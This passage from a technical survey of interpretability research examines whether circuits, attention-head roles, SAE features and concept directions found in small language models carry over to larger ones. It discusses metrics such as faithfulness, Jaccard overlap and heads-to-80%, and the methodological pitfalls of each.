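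Low overlap is therefore compatible with one mechanism or with two. To interpret it, researchers need to know how much repeated searches in the same model overlap, and whether the circuits work on each other's inputs. The second check is harder across sizes. Researchers can't move a connection from a 410M model into a 1.4B model, so they have to run the same interventions in each and compare the results. It is also unclear how far the finding extends, because it comes from copying and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, in one family of fairly small models. ACDC's circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, which could hide some specialisation.

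### Similar circuits for unrelated tasks

High overlap between circuits can also mislead. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two fast search methods on GPT-2 small. Both found circuits that shared most of their components with reference circuits, but one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit is consistent across examples and specific to that task in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The six tasks were the Mary-and-John task, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours and two sets of science questions. The first version of the paper used seven models. The revised version reports five, all between 2B and 4B parameters, along with training checkpoints of a 1B model. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components that an attribution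 method scored as most important. The task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of the examples.

When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were consistent but not specific to their task. The task's circuit covered a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The pattern reversed for individual MLP neurons, where the task's circuit covered a median of only 4% of an example's circuit, but removing it lowered accuracy by 29 points more than removing another task's. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. The circuits also depended more on the search method than on the task. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

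Shared component types are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the models use those components for many tasks. If a small and a large model both rely on early MLPs and a few widely used heads for the Mary-and-John task, the match may only show that both models have general-purpose components. A sensible control is to check whether the small model's circuit for this task is more similar to the large model's circuit for the same task than to the large model's circuit for addition.

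Model shape can also affect how specific a circuit seems. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLPs, so a 10% circuit has about 23 components and can consist almost entirely of MLPs. Under one method, the circuits in the two Gemma models were 94% and 99% MLPs. Qwen3 4B has 1,188 components but only 36 MLPs, so a 10% circuit has to include many attention heads.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Hanna and colleagues define it as

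*F* = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′).

Here *b* is the full model's score on normal inputs, such as the margin between "Mary" and "John", and *b*′ is its score on corrupted inputs, where a third name replaces the second "John". The circuit's score, *m*, comes from running the model on normal inputs while every connection outside the circuit carries activations from the corrupted ones. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. If *b* is 4, *b*′ is 0 and *m* is 3.4, faithfulness is 0.85. Wang and colleagues reported 87% on a similar measure for the GPT-2 small circuit, but they replaced activations with averages.

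Model size can change a circuit's faithfulness by changing the denominator, *b* − *b*′. If a circuit falls short of the full model by 0.3, its faithfulness is 0.93 when the denominator is 4 but only 0.4 when the denominator is 0.5. A small model that can barely do the task will therefore seem to have a worse circuit. Some studies instead use KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) considers KL divergence unsuitable for comparing tasks because it has no upper limit, and comparisons between model sizes have the same problem.

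The number of connections allowed in the circuit also matters. A model's total number of possible connections doesn't grow steadily with its parameter count. Pythia 410M has about 80,600, while Pythia 1B has only about 10,000 because it has fewer layers and heads. A circuit of 1,000 connections is therefore about 1.2% of the first model's total and 10% of the second's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and combines scores from many circuit sizes instead of relying on one.

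Researchers also differ in whether they keep only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of a selected component. Makou and colleagues compared the two approaches on the connections common to all five conditions. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model. This choice alone could determine whether a circuit seems to become more or less faithful as models grow.

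### Jaccard overlap

The overlap figures above are Jaccard indices. For two sets *A* and *B*,

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The sets can also contain features. If 40 SAE features are active on an English sentence, 50 on its French translation and 30 on both, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. Researchers can calculate this inside each model and compare the results across sizes, without having to match features between models.

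The index depends on what share of the available items each set contains. Two random sets that each contain a share *p* of the items overlap by about *p*/(2 − *p*). ACDC kept 31% of the connections in Pythia 70M and 2.8% in the 1.4B model, so the overlap expected by chance falls from 0.18 to 0.01. The overlap between repeated searches fell from 0.80 in the 70M model to 0.39 in the 1.4B model, and the lower chance overlap explains part of that drop, but not most of it.

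If the number of active features stays fixed, a larger SAE dictionary lowers the overlap expected by chance in the same way. It may also split a broad feature, such as one for city names, into several narrow ones, some of which respond to only one language. The larger dictionary would then reduce the overlap between English and French even if the model stayed the same.

The maximum possible *J* is lower when the sets differ in size. If one circuit has 100 connections and the other contains all of them plus 300 more, *J* is only 0.25. *Circuit Compositions* therefore also divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 in this example. Pooling models of different sizes can also produce a misleading correlation. Across all five Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the share of a model's connections that are in a circuit and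 the share of the circuit's connections that are common to all conditions. Within each model, the correlation averaged 0.01.

### Heads-to-80%

Venkatesh measures how concentrated a circuit is by removing attention heads one after another, starting with the most damaging, until the model has lost 80% of its performance on the task. If *M*<sub>0</sub> is the original score and *M*<sub>k</sub> the score after removing *k* heads, heads-to-80% is the smallest *k* for which

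(*M*<sub>0</sub> − *M*<sub>k</sub>) / *M*<sub>0</sub> ≥ 0.8.

A low number means the task depends on a few heads. The measure is only meaningful for models that can do the task. Pythia 160M did worse than chance on a test of induction heads, so its entry of "more than 20" reflects the lack of a working circuit, not a widely distributed one.

Larger models usually have more heads, which can raise the number of heads in a circuit even if its organisation stays the same. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found identifiable specialised roles for 27 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M and 65 of the 384 in Pythia 410M. The count more than doubled, but the share stayed at 17–19%. Gupta and colleagues identified 98 retrieval heads in Pythia 410M, 27 in the 1B model and 266 in the 6.9B model. As shares of each model's heads, these were 26%, 21% and 26%, which varied much less than the counts.

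Shared keys and values can instead lower the number. Removing a KV head disrupts every attention head that uses it, and the larger Llama 3.1 models have more attention heads per KV head. A circuit could then seem more concentrated in the larger model because each removal affects more attention heads.

Backup mechanisms also change with size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing retrieval heads that directly contributed 0.5 points to the margin between the two names. In the 410M model the rest of the network made up for the whole loss, while in the 12B model the margin fell by 0.38. One reason is that copy-suppression heads suppress the correct answer much more strongly in the small model, and suppress it less when the retrieval heads stop promoting it. A small model may therefore need to lose more heads before its performance drops by 80%, even if its retrieval heads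 contribute no more than those of a large one. Dividing by the total number of heads doesn't correct for this. Researchers also have to compare the removed heads' direct contribution with the damage to the output.

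## Circuits across model sizes

Research on how circuits change with model size largely began with the Pythia models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the circuits for four tasks in models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, over the course of their training on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, choosing "he" or "she" for a name mentioned earlier, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

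### The same algorithm with different heads

To find each circuit, Tigges and colleagues estimated how much the output would change if each connection carried activations from an altered sentence, such as one where Mary gives the drink. They kept the highest-scoring connections until the circuit reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. Estimating is less accurate than testing the connections one by one, but fast enough to repeat at many checkpoints. They still left the 6.9B and 12B models out of this step because of the compute required, and only measured how well those two did the tasks.

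The same types of component appeared at similar points in training at every size. In most models, induction heads emerged after about two billion tokens. Name mover heads emerged after two to eight billion tokens, during or just before the period when the models learned the Mary-and-John task. Larger models didn't always learn the task sooner. The learning curves of the 6.9B and 12B models were more like the 160M model's than like those of the models in between.

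Individual heads often changed roles. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after four billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which finds the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this role late in training, just as a head in a later layer took it on. The model's performance hardly changed.

To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the Mary-and-John circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing that information on, and raising or lowering the scores of the names. For each step, they measured the effect of heads of the expected type as a share of the effect of all heads that could contribute. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in the models from 160M to 2.8B. The 70M model never learned the task. The shares didn't shift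 sharply when individual heads changed roles. The only notable difference between sizes was that the 160M model didn't use duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the same word.

Even with a share of 50%, unclassified heads could do half of a step. The heads' roles are also disputed. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia by suppressing the wrong name, while Gupta and colleagues found that they suppress the correct one. One possible reason is that Tigges and colleagues counted a head in this analysis only if removing it reduced the margin for the correct name, which would exclude heads that work against the answer.

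Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of attention heads and MLPs in a circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. With at most six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the result for years is significant.

Circuit size seems to follow the number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. The shares Makou and colleagues report for their copying task work out to about 400 connections per circuit at 70M, 1,400 at 160M, 3,500 at 410M, 900 at 1B and 2,300 at 1.4B. The drop at 1B makes sense because that model has a third as many heads as the 410M model.

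Tigges and colleagues stress that they studied a single family, whose members share an architecture and a training setup. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the smallest model performed about equally well by the end of training. On such easy tasks, a larger model would gain little from a different algorithm. Harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and researchers can't tell from small models which one a large model uses.

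### Grouped-query attention

Pythia also differs from most newer models in its attention. It uses multi-head attention, where no keys or values are shared, instead of grouped-query attention (GQA). If a GQA layer has *h* attention heads and *n* KV heads, each KV head serves *r* = *h*/*n* attention heads. The output of head *i*, before it goes back into the residual stream, is

softmax(*Q*<sub>i</sub> *K*<sub>g</sub><sup>T</sup> / √*d*) *V*<sub>g</sub>, where *g* = ⌊*i*/*r*⌋.

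Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the number of dimensions per head, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Multi-head attention is the case where *r* = 1. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 attention heads and two KV heads per layer, so heads 0 to 5 share one set of keys and values and heads 6 to 11 share the other. Heads that share a set can still attend to different tokens because each has its own queries, but they all copy from the same values.

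Venkatesh argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in a few heads and matters more than model size. The study compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on the Mary-and-John task, on induction with random repeated sequences, and on facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. For the facts task, it tested each model on the facts that model could recall and on a smaller set that all three models in its family could recall. The table gives heads-to-80%, the number of heads that must be removed to destroy 80% of performance.

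| Model | Attention heads | Heads per KV head | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 1 | 5 | >20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

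Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ most clearly on induction. Excluding Pythia 160M, which can't do the task, the number rises from 22 to 28 in Pythia but stays between 2 and 6 across a 14-fold range of sizes in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes this to a bottleneck that forms when one KV head serves six or seven attention heads. If that is right, most frontier models might be easier to study than researchers expect, since they use GQA or something similar.

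The results for facts are less consistent. For the facts that each Pythia model knows, the number of heads falls from 135 to 36 to 4, which would suggest that the circuit becomes more concentrated with size. For the shared facts, the number falls to 50 and then rises to 93. Pythia 160M has only 144 heads, so a set of 135 hardly isolates a circuit.

### Does sharing keys and values concentrate circuits?

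Part of the contrast arises because one removal disables a single attention head in Pythia but six or seven in Qwen2.5. Counted in heads, Qwen2.5's removals for induction could total as many as 14 at 0.5B, 36 at 1.5B and 42 at 7B, compared with 22 in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Between those two Pythia models, the number of heads removed rises, but their share of the model's heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%.

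Besides attention, the two families differ in their tokenizers and training methods, and Qwen2.5's training dataset is 60 times as large as Pythia's. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia got sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 got questions. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models trained with and without it.

In each of the 1.5B and 7B models, removing one KV head in layer 0, the first layer, did the most damage on both names and facts. This raises a more serious doubt, because tracking who gave whom a drink and recalling that Paris is the capital of France have little in common except that the model has to read the words first. Removing this head may therefore disrupt the reading of any text, not a particular circuit.

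*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found something similar in a small transformer with four layers of four heads each. After training, removing any layer-0 head greatly increased the error, which the paper attributes to the heads' role in reading the input. It also cautions that replacing a head's output with zeros gives later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. Venkatesh's removals also set values to zero, so they have the same problem.

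As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers, which caused no damage. But that doesn't show what the layer-0 heads do. A better control would be to remove the same KV head and measure the effect on ordinary text or an unrelated task, much as Li and Subramani did with whole circuits.

Removing the top KV head made the 0.5B and 1.5B models prefer "John" to "Mary". This suggests a more specific effect than general failure, since a model that had stopped working should have no strong preference. However, a model that could no longer tell the roles of the two names apart might also favour "John" because it occurs twice.

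### The abrupt change between 0.5B and 1.5B

Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" within Qwen2.5. For names, the most important KV head is in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in layer 0 of the 1.5B and 7B models. For facts, it moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Disabling attention in layer 0 reduced accuracy on facts by 36.4% at 0.5B, 97.2% at 1.5B and 92.8% at 7B. Venkatesh attributes these losses to a single KV head in the text but to all the heads in the layer in the table's caption, so it is unclear how much was disabled.

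The paper's text and results table also conflict on how many removals it took to break the 0.5B model's ability to recall facts. The text gives eight, which would mean the circuit became much more concentrated by 1.5B. The table gives one, the same as for the larger models, which would mean only the circuit's location changed. The model still had 12.7% accuracy with layers 0 and 4 both disabled, which suggests a backup route and fits the text better.

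Three models are too few to show that the change is abrupt, either. There is no Qwen2.5 model between 0.5B and 1.5B, and these two also differ in shape, since the 0.5B model has 24 layers of 14 heads and the 1.5B model has 28 layers of 12. The 0.5B model might also be an exception, because there is only one training run per size. And if removing the layer-0 head disrupts text processing in general, the change may have more to do with how these models process words than with circuits for names or facts. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful when extrapolating from small models, because nothing in the 0.5B model would have led a researcher to look in layer 0 of the larger ones.

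### Comparing numbers in three families

If GQA alone concentrated circuits, other model families that use it should have concentrated circuits too. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six GQA models between 1.7B and 9B parameters that answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" almost perfectly. They ran each model on a false comparison, inserted one attention head's output from the true version, and measured how far the answer moved from "No" towards "Yes", with 1 meaning a complete switch.

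In Qwen2.5 3B, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, while the next highest scored 0.07. A signal separating true from false comparisons became visible in the residual stream right after this layer. Strengthening or reversing the signal in the heads' output shifted the answer roughly in proportion and often flipped it. Qwen3 1.7B had a similar pair of heads, and Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B had one main head each. In all four models, these heads were 61–67% of the way through the layers.

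In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was already visible before the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models compute the comparison earlier and spread it over many components. The evidence for this is stronger in Gemma, whose top two heads scored only 0.08 and 0.07, than in Llama, whose top two scored 0.23 and 0.09. Llama's gap is wider than that of Qwen2.5 7B (0.22 and 0.13).

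Bhardia and colleagues could also have missed a weaker signal earlier in the Qwen models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and looked only at the top two.

The four Qwen models come from two generations, with two sizes in each, so they don't form a single series. In Qwen2.5, the strongest connection that Bhardia and colleagues measured between heads fell from 0.15 at 3B to 0.06 at 7B. In Qwen3, it fell from 0.40 at 1.7B to 0.02 at 4B, but for the 4B model they traced a neighbouring head instead of the one they had identified as most important. The Llama and Gemma models were instruction-tuned and larger than all the Qwen models, so their differences from Qwen may not come from model family alone.

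### The same parts in a different balance

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a fuller picture of how a circuit grows with model size. It studies how four Qwen3 models learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. The prompt might label a dozen sentences "foo" if they are pleasant and "bar" if they are complaints, then ask for the label of a new sentence. Attention heads in the middle layers attach to each label a record of the kind of sentence it followed. Reader heads in later layers match the new sentence against these records and copy the right label. Brake heads mostly work against the last label in the prompt.

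Gao and Gao removed the heads in the upper part of each model one at a time. They counted a head as a reader if removing it reliably lowered the margin for the correct label, and as a brake if removing it raised the margin. They measured effects in nats, where a gain of 1 nat multiplies the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's by about 2.7.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
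| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Readers as a share of heads tested | 24% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| Readers' summed effect (nats) | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Largest reader's share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |

Models of every size had readers, brakes and a signal that turns the readers on once a label has occurred twice. The readers' summed effect grew steadily with model size, but their share of the tested heads did not. The counts of readers and brakes are approximate because, with the 95% intervals that Gao and Gao used, chance would add about 7 of each among 288 irrelevant heads and about 16 of each among 640.

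These models all use GQA, yet no single reader accounted for more than 22% of the margin. This counts against Venkatesh's claim, but not decisively, because Gao and Gao removed individual attention heads rather than the KV heads behind them. When they tested KV heads in Qwen3 4B, 3 of the 72 in the reader layers carried about half the information about which label was which. The same circuit can therefore look distributed or concentrated, depending on which unit the researcher removes.

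The balance between the parts also changed with size, and the model's behaviour changed with it. In one test, the labels were real words with their meanings swapped, so sentences about animals were labelled "food". Wei and colleagues had found in 2023 that only large models follow such labels. Gao and Gao measured the influence of the examples and of the words' usual meanings separately. At 0.6B, these were 1.07 and 1.10 nats, so they nearly cancelled out. At 8B, they were 3.90 and 2.85 nats, so the examples had the stronger influence by 1.05 nats. A researcher who had studied only the smallest model could have predicted which parts the 8B model has, but not how it would answer.

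The size at which a circuit appears can also vary between model families. Qwen3 0.6B developed the reader heads and learned the task, but the larger OLMo-2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, did neither.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found another shift in balance as models grew. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task that the examples demonstrate, became more important relative to induction heads. But induction scores stayed similar across sizes, and function-vector scores showed no clear trend. A researcher who only checked whether both types were present would have missed the change.

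### Stable roles, changing heads

Models from different families can also use similar algorithms. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how models track which things belong together. If a text says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, a model can answer "Who loves pie?" by using the position of the pair in the text, the word "pie", or a direct pointer to Ann. The study swapped activations between prompts and found all three mechanisms in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2B to 72B parameters. Their relative influence depended on where the pair was in the text.

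*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) found similar agreement on a narrower task, choosing "them" to refer to "Mary and her sister". The same kinds of attention heads selected the pronoun in Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 1.7B and GPT-2 medium. The two Qwen3 models have the same number of layers and heads, so comparing them is a weak test of the effect of size.

These findings are compatible with the differences between families in the number-comparison study, because different sets of heads can carry out the same algorithm. Gao and Gao found their circuit in both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, but the Llama brakes were hard to detect. No single Llama head they tested changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. Yet removing the 24 heads most likely to be brakes raised it by 1.90 nats, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12. A search for a few outstanding heads, like the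 search in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, could easily miss such a group.

Some component types are stable even when much of the surrounding circuit varies. In the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted, the share of connections common to all five conditions fell from 66% in Pythia 70M to 15% in the 1.4B model. But 85–100% of the core copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, was common to all five conditions.

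Location is less predictable. Gao and Gao found that the five strongest readers in Qwen3 4B were also the five strongest in the 8B model, with the same layer and head numbers, and the same was true of the five strongest brakes. The match is surprising because head numbers are arbitrary. Gao and Gao couldn't tell whether it came from the models' initialisation, the order of the training data or the task. If it came from initialisation or data order, there is no reason to expect it in a frontier model from another developer. It may not even hold for Qwen3 models with different numbers of layers or heads, since the 4B and 8B models have the same number of each. In Llama 3.2 3B, the readers start halfway up the model, at layer 14 of 28, while in Qwen3 4B they start at layer 21 of 36.

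The evidence on redundancy is mixed. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of induction, depending on the model. In Pythia 2.8B, removing a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of it, while removing random heads from outside the group destroyed 2.9%.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied attention heads that help Pythia distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. Removing them impaired this ability in the 14M model. In the 410M model, removing them had little effect on average and none in the best-performing layer, which the paper attributes to overlap between heads. But Gupta and colleagues' comparison of Pythia 410M and 12B showed that backup between heads doesn't simply increase with size.

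Removing a few heads is a poor test of a prediction about a larger model, because other heads can take over their work. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) argues that every frontier model would need its own circuit analysis. It suggests that researchers can still use small models to learn which regularities to look for, such as a reliance on previous-token heads, even if the particular heads differ in larger models.

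## Features and concept directions across model sizes

As models in a family get larger, a feature can stay much the same, split into several more specific ones, gain its own neuron or direction, or appear for the first time. Features are easier to compare than circuits in one respect, because researchers can give every model the same labelled text and check which labels its activations distinguish. But probes find only features that someone has labelled, and the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary limits how many features it can find.

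### Single neurons in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made the first broad survey of these changes. They searched seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, whether a word is a verb, or what a person's occupation is. For each feature, they trained probes that could use only *k* neurons from one layer's MLP, and lowered *k* from 256 to 1. If one neuron classifies the text nearly as well as 256 do, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that feature.

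On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as model size increased, while those of parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of a text's appearance, the smallest models used fewer neurons than the larger ones.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may first learn the features that help most with prediction, so even a small model has the common ones but only a large model has the rare ones. Features may also split. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online posts that use capitals for emphasis. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons in the larger model, so the feature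 would seem to have disappeared even though the larger model represents capital letters in more detail.

A neuron can also detect the same feature equally well in a small and a large model but matter far less in the large one. Ablating a neuron that responds to French raised the 70M model's loss on French text by 8%, but ablating one in the 6.9B model raised it by only 0.2%. That effect is about 40 times smaller, roughly in line with the larger model having about 43 times as many MLP neurons. The experiment doesn't show whether the 6.9B model spreads its handling of French over more neurons or has backup components that take over when one is ablated.

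Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to hold for GPT-4. They also acknowledged that they had studied only one model family, and that its 6.9B model was less than a tenth the size of the frontier models of the time.

### Truth, space and time in Llama 2

Later in 2023, two studies looked for directions in the residual stream of Llama 2, which comes in 7B, 13B and 70B versions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plotted the activations for simple true and false statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along the two directions in which the activations varied most.

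In the 7B model, representations of number comparisons clustered by superficial properties, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement shared one direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

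The plots show only the most prominent directions, so they could miss a truth direction in the 7B model that varies less than the wording does. Directions can also change with depth. In the 13B model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers. Comparing two sizes at one layer each could therefore show the same process at different stages.

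Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the 13B and 70B models. They added a truth direction to the activations for false translations from Spanish and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true, with 1 meaning that it became as confident in them as in true translations. When they fitted the direction to statements about cities by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, the score rose from 0.13 at 13B to 0.55 at 70B. When they instead computed the direction from the same data by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.58. Whether the truth direction appears to sharpen with size therefore depends on the method used to find it.

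The subtraction method's score rose with model size on only one of the five training sets, from 0.26 to 0.66. That set contained number comparisons using both "larger than" and "smaller than". The directions for these two kinds of statement were opposed at 13B, so averaging over them probably cancelled much of the signal in that model. The result supports the claim that the two directions merge by 70B, but not a general claim that truth directions get stronger with size.

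Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest how a general truth direction could form in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps predict the rest. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps but took much longer to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn the same way, a small model might lack a general truth direction because it knows too few facts or because its training ended too early.

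The other Llama 2 study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), tested whether models represent where places are and when things happened. It gave the models tens of thousands of names and headlines and trained linear probes on their activations to predict coordinates or dates. The table gives *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in coordinates or dates that the probe accounts for in unseen examples.

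| Predicted from activations | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, books and films | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

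Every row rises with size, but the improvement for places worldwide is small and nearly disappears under a stricter test. Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then tested the probe on places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. The error was 0.17 at 7B and 0.16 at both 13B and 70B. By that measure, the 7B model already represented the rough locations of places about as well as the larger models, which added detail about obscure places such as New York's schools and churches. Whether a feature appears to sharpen with model size can therefore depend on how hard the examples are.

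Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same probes on six Pythia models, which did far worse than Llama 2. They suspect this is because Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. If so, size alone is a poor guide to how well a model represents geography.

### What concept vectors preserve between models

Subtracting one average from another requires matched examples for each concept, which long limited researchers to a few concepts at a time. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write the examples. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as "admitting error" and "hiding error", the models wrote 1,000 stories per side in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories share a premise and characters and differ only in which side they express. The two million stories cost about $500 in total.

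The concept vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sides. Scherbakov and colleagues calculated these vectors in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors identified examples of their concepts in real conversations and web text, and adding a vector to a model's activations pushed the model's answers towards the concept.

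Vectors from Qwen and Gemma cannot be compared directly because the models' residual streams have different widths and axes. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore compared how the vectors relate to each other within each model. They measured the cosine between every two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This gave each concept a profile of 1,035 similarities. When they ranked the similarities and correlated the rankings between models, the median correlation was 0.987. If "warmth" is close to "empathy" and far from "unit analysis" in one model, the same is almost certainly true in the others. Agreement was lowest for procedural concepts, with a correlation of 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution".

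The words that the vectors promote matched much less closely across models. A researcher can pass a vector through the model's output layer and list the tokens whose scores it raises most. For the same concept in two models, the top 20 words had a Jaccard overlap of 0.028, or only about one shared word, though this is well above the 0.001 expected by chance. For "instant gratification", all three lists included a form of "immediate", but Llama's also had fragments such as "apid" and Gemma's had "cepat", Indonesian for "fast". Different vocabularies explain only part of the mismatch, because the overlap was still only 0.055 when the comparison was limited to English content words matched by their stems.

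Some of the models' agreement about relations may come from the stories, which were the same for every model. Word counts alone could distinguish the two sides of most pairs. When Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs, eight of the vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, so the vectors don't depend on just a few words. A stronger control would be to build the same table of similarities from word counts and compare it with the models' tables.

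All six models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the study compares model families and can't show how the results change with size. If relations among concepts are as stable across sizes as they are across families, researchers could use small models to predict which concepts lie close together in a frontier model, but not which direction represents each concept. Running the same stories through the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B would test whether the relations are that stable across sizes.

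### How the size of a dictionary affects the result

Researchers training an SAE must choose how many features its dictionary contains and how many can be active at once, and both choices affect what seems to change with model size.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a series of OpenAI models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. The error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. For GPT-4 itself, the formula they fitted gives, for *n* features in the dictionary and 32 active ones,

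error ≈ 1.49 *n*<sup>−0.163</sup> + 0.20,

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features leaves an error of about 0.51, and one with a thousand times as many leaves 0.30. Halving the part of the error that depends on *n* takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. The remaining 0.20 stays however large the dictionary is.

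If researchers use the same SAE dictionary size for every model, they get a coarser description of the larger ones. Suppose a small model has 10,000 features, a large one has 50,000, and both get a dictionary of 16,384. The small model's features all fit, but the large model has about three features for each dictionary entry, so its SAE has to leave out rare features or merge related ones. The large model might have separate features for capital letters in abbreviations, Python constants and shouting, while its SAE shows a single feature for capital letters, like the small model's. Researchers could then miss that the feature had split.

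Giving the larger model a larger dictionary can cause the opposite mistake, because the SAE may split one of the model's features into several. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that a smaller share of features had a specialised role in attention in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2. The Llama dictionary had 32,768 features, twice as many as the Gemma 2 9B dictionary. If an SAE represents one direction as the sum of two features, each feature gets only part of the score and may fall below the threshold. Llama's share would also be smaller if both models had the same number of specialised features, because its dictionary is larger.

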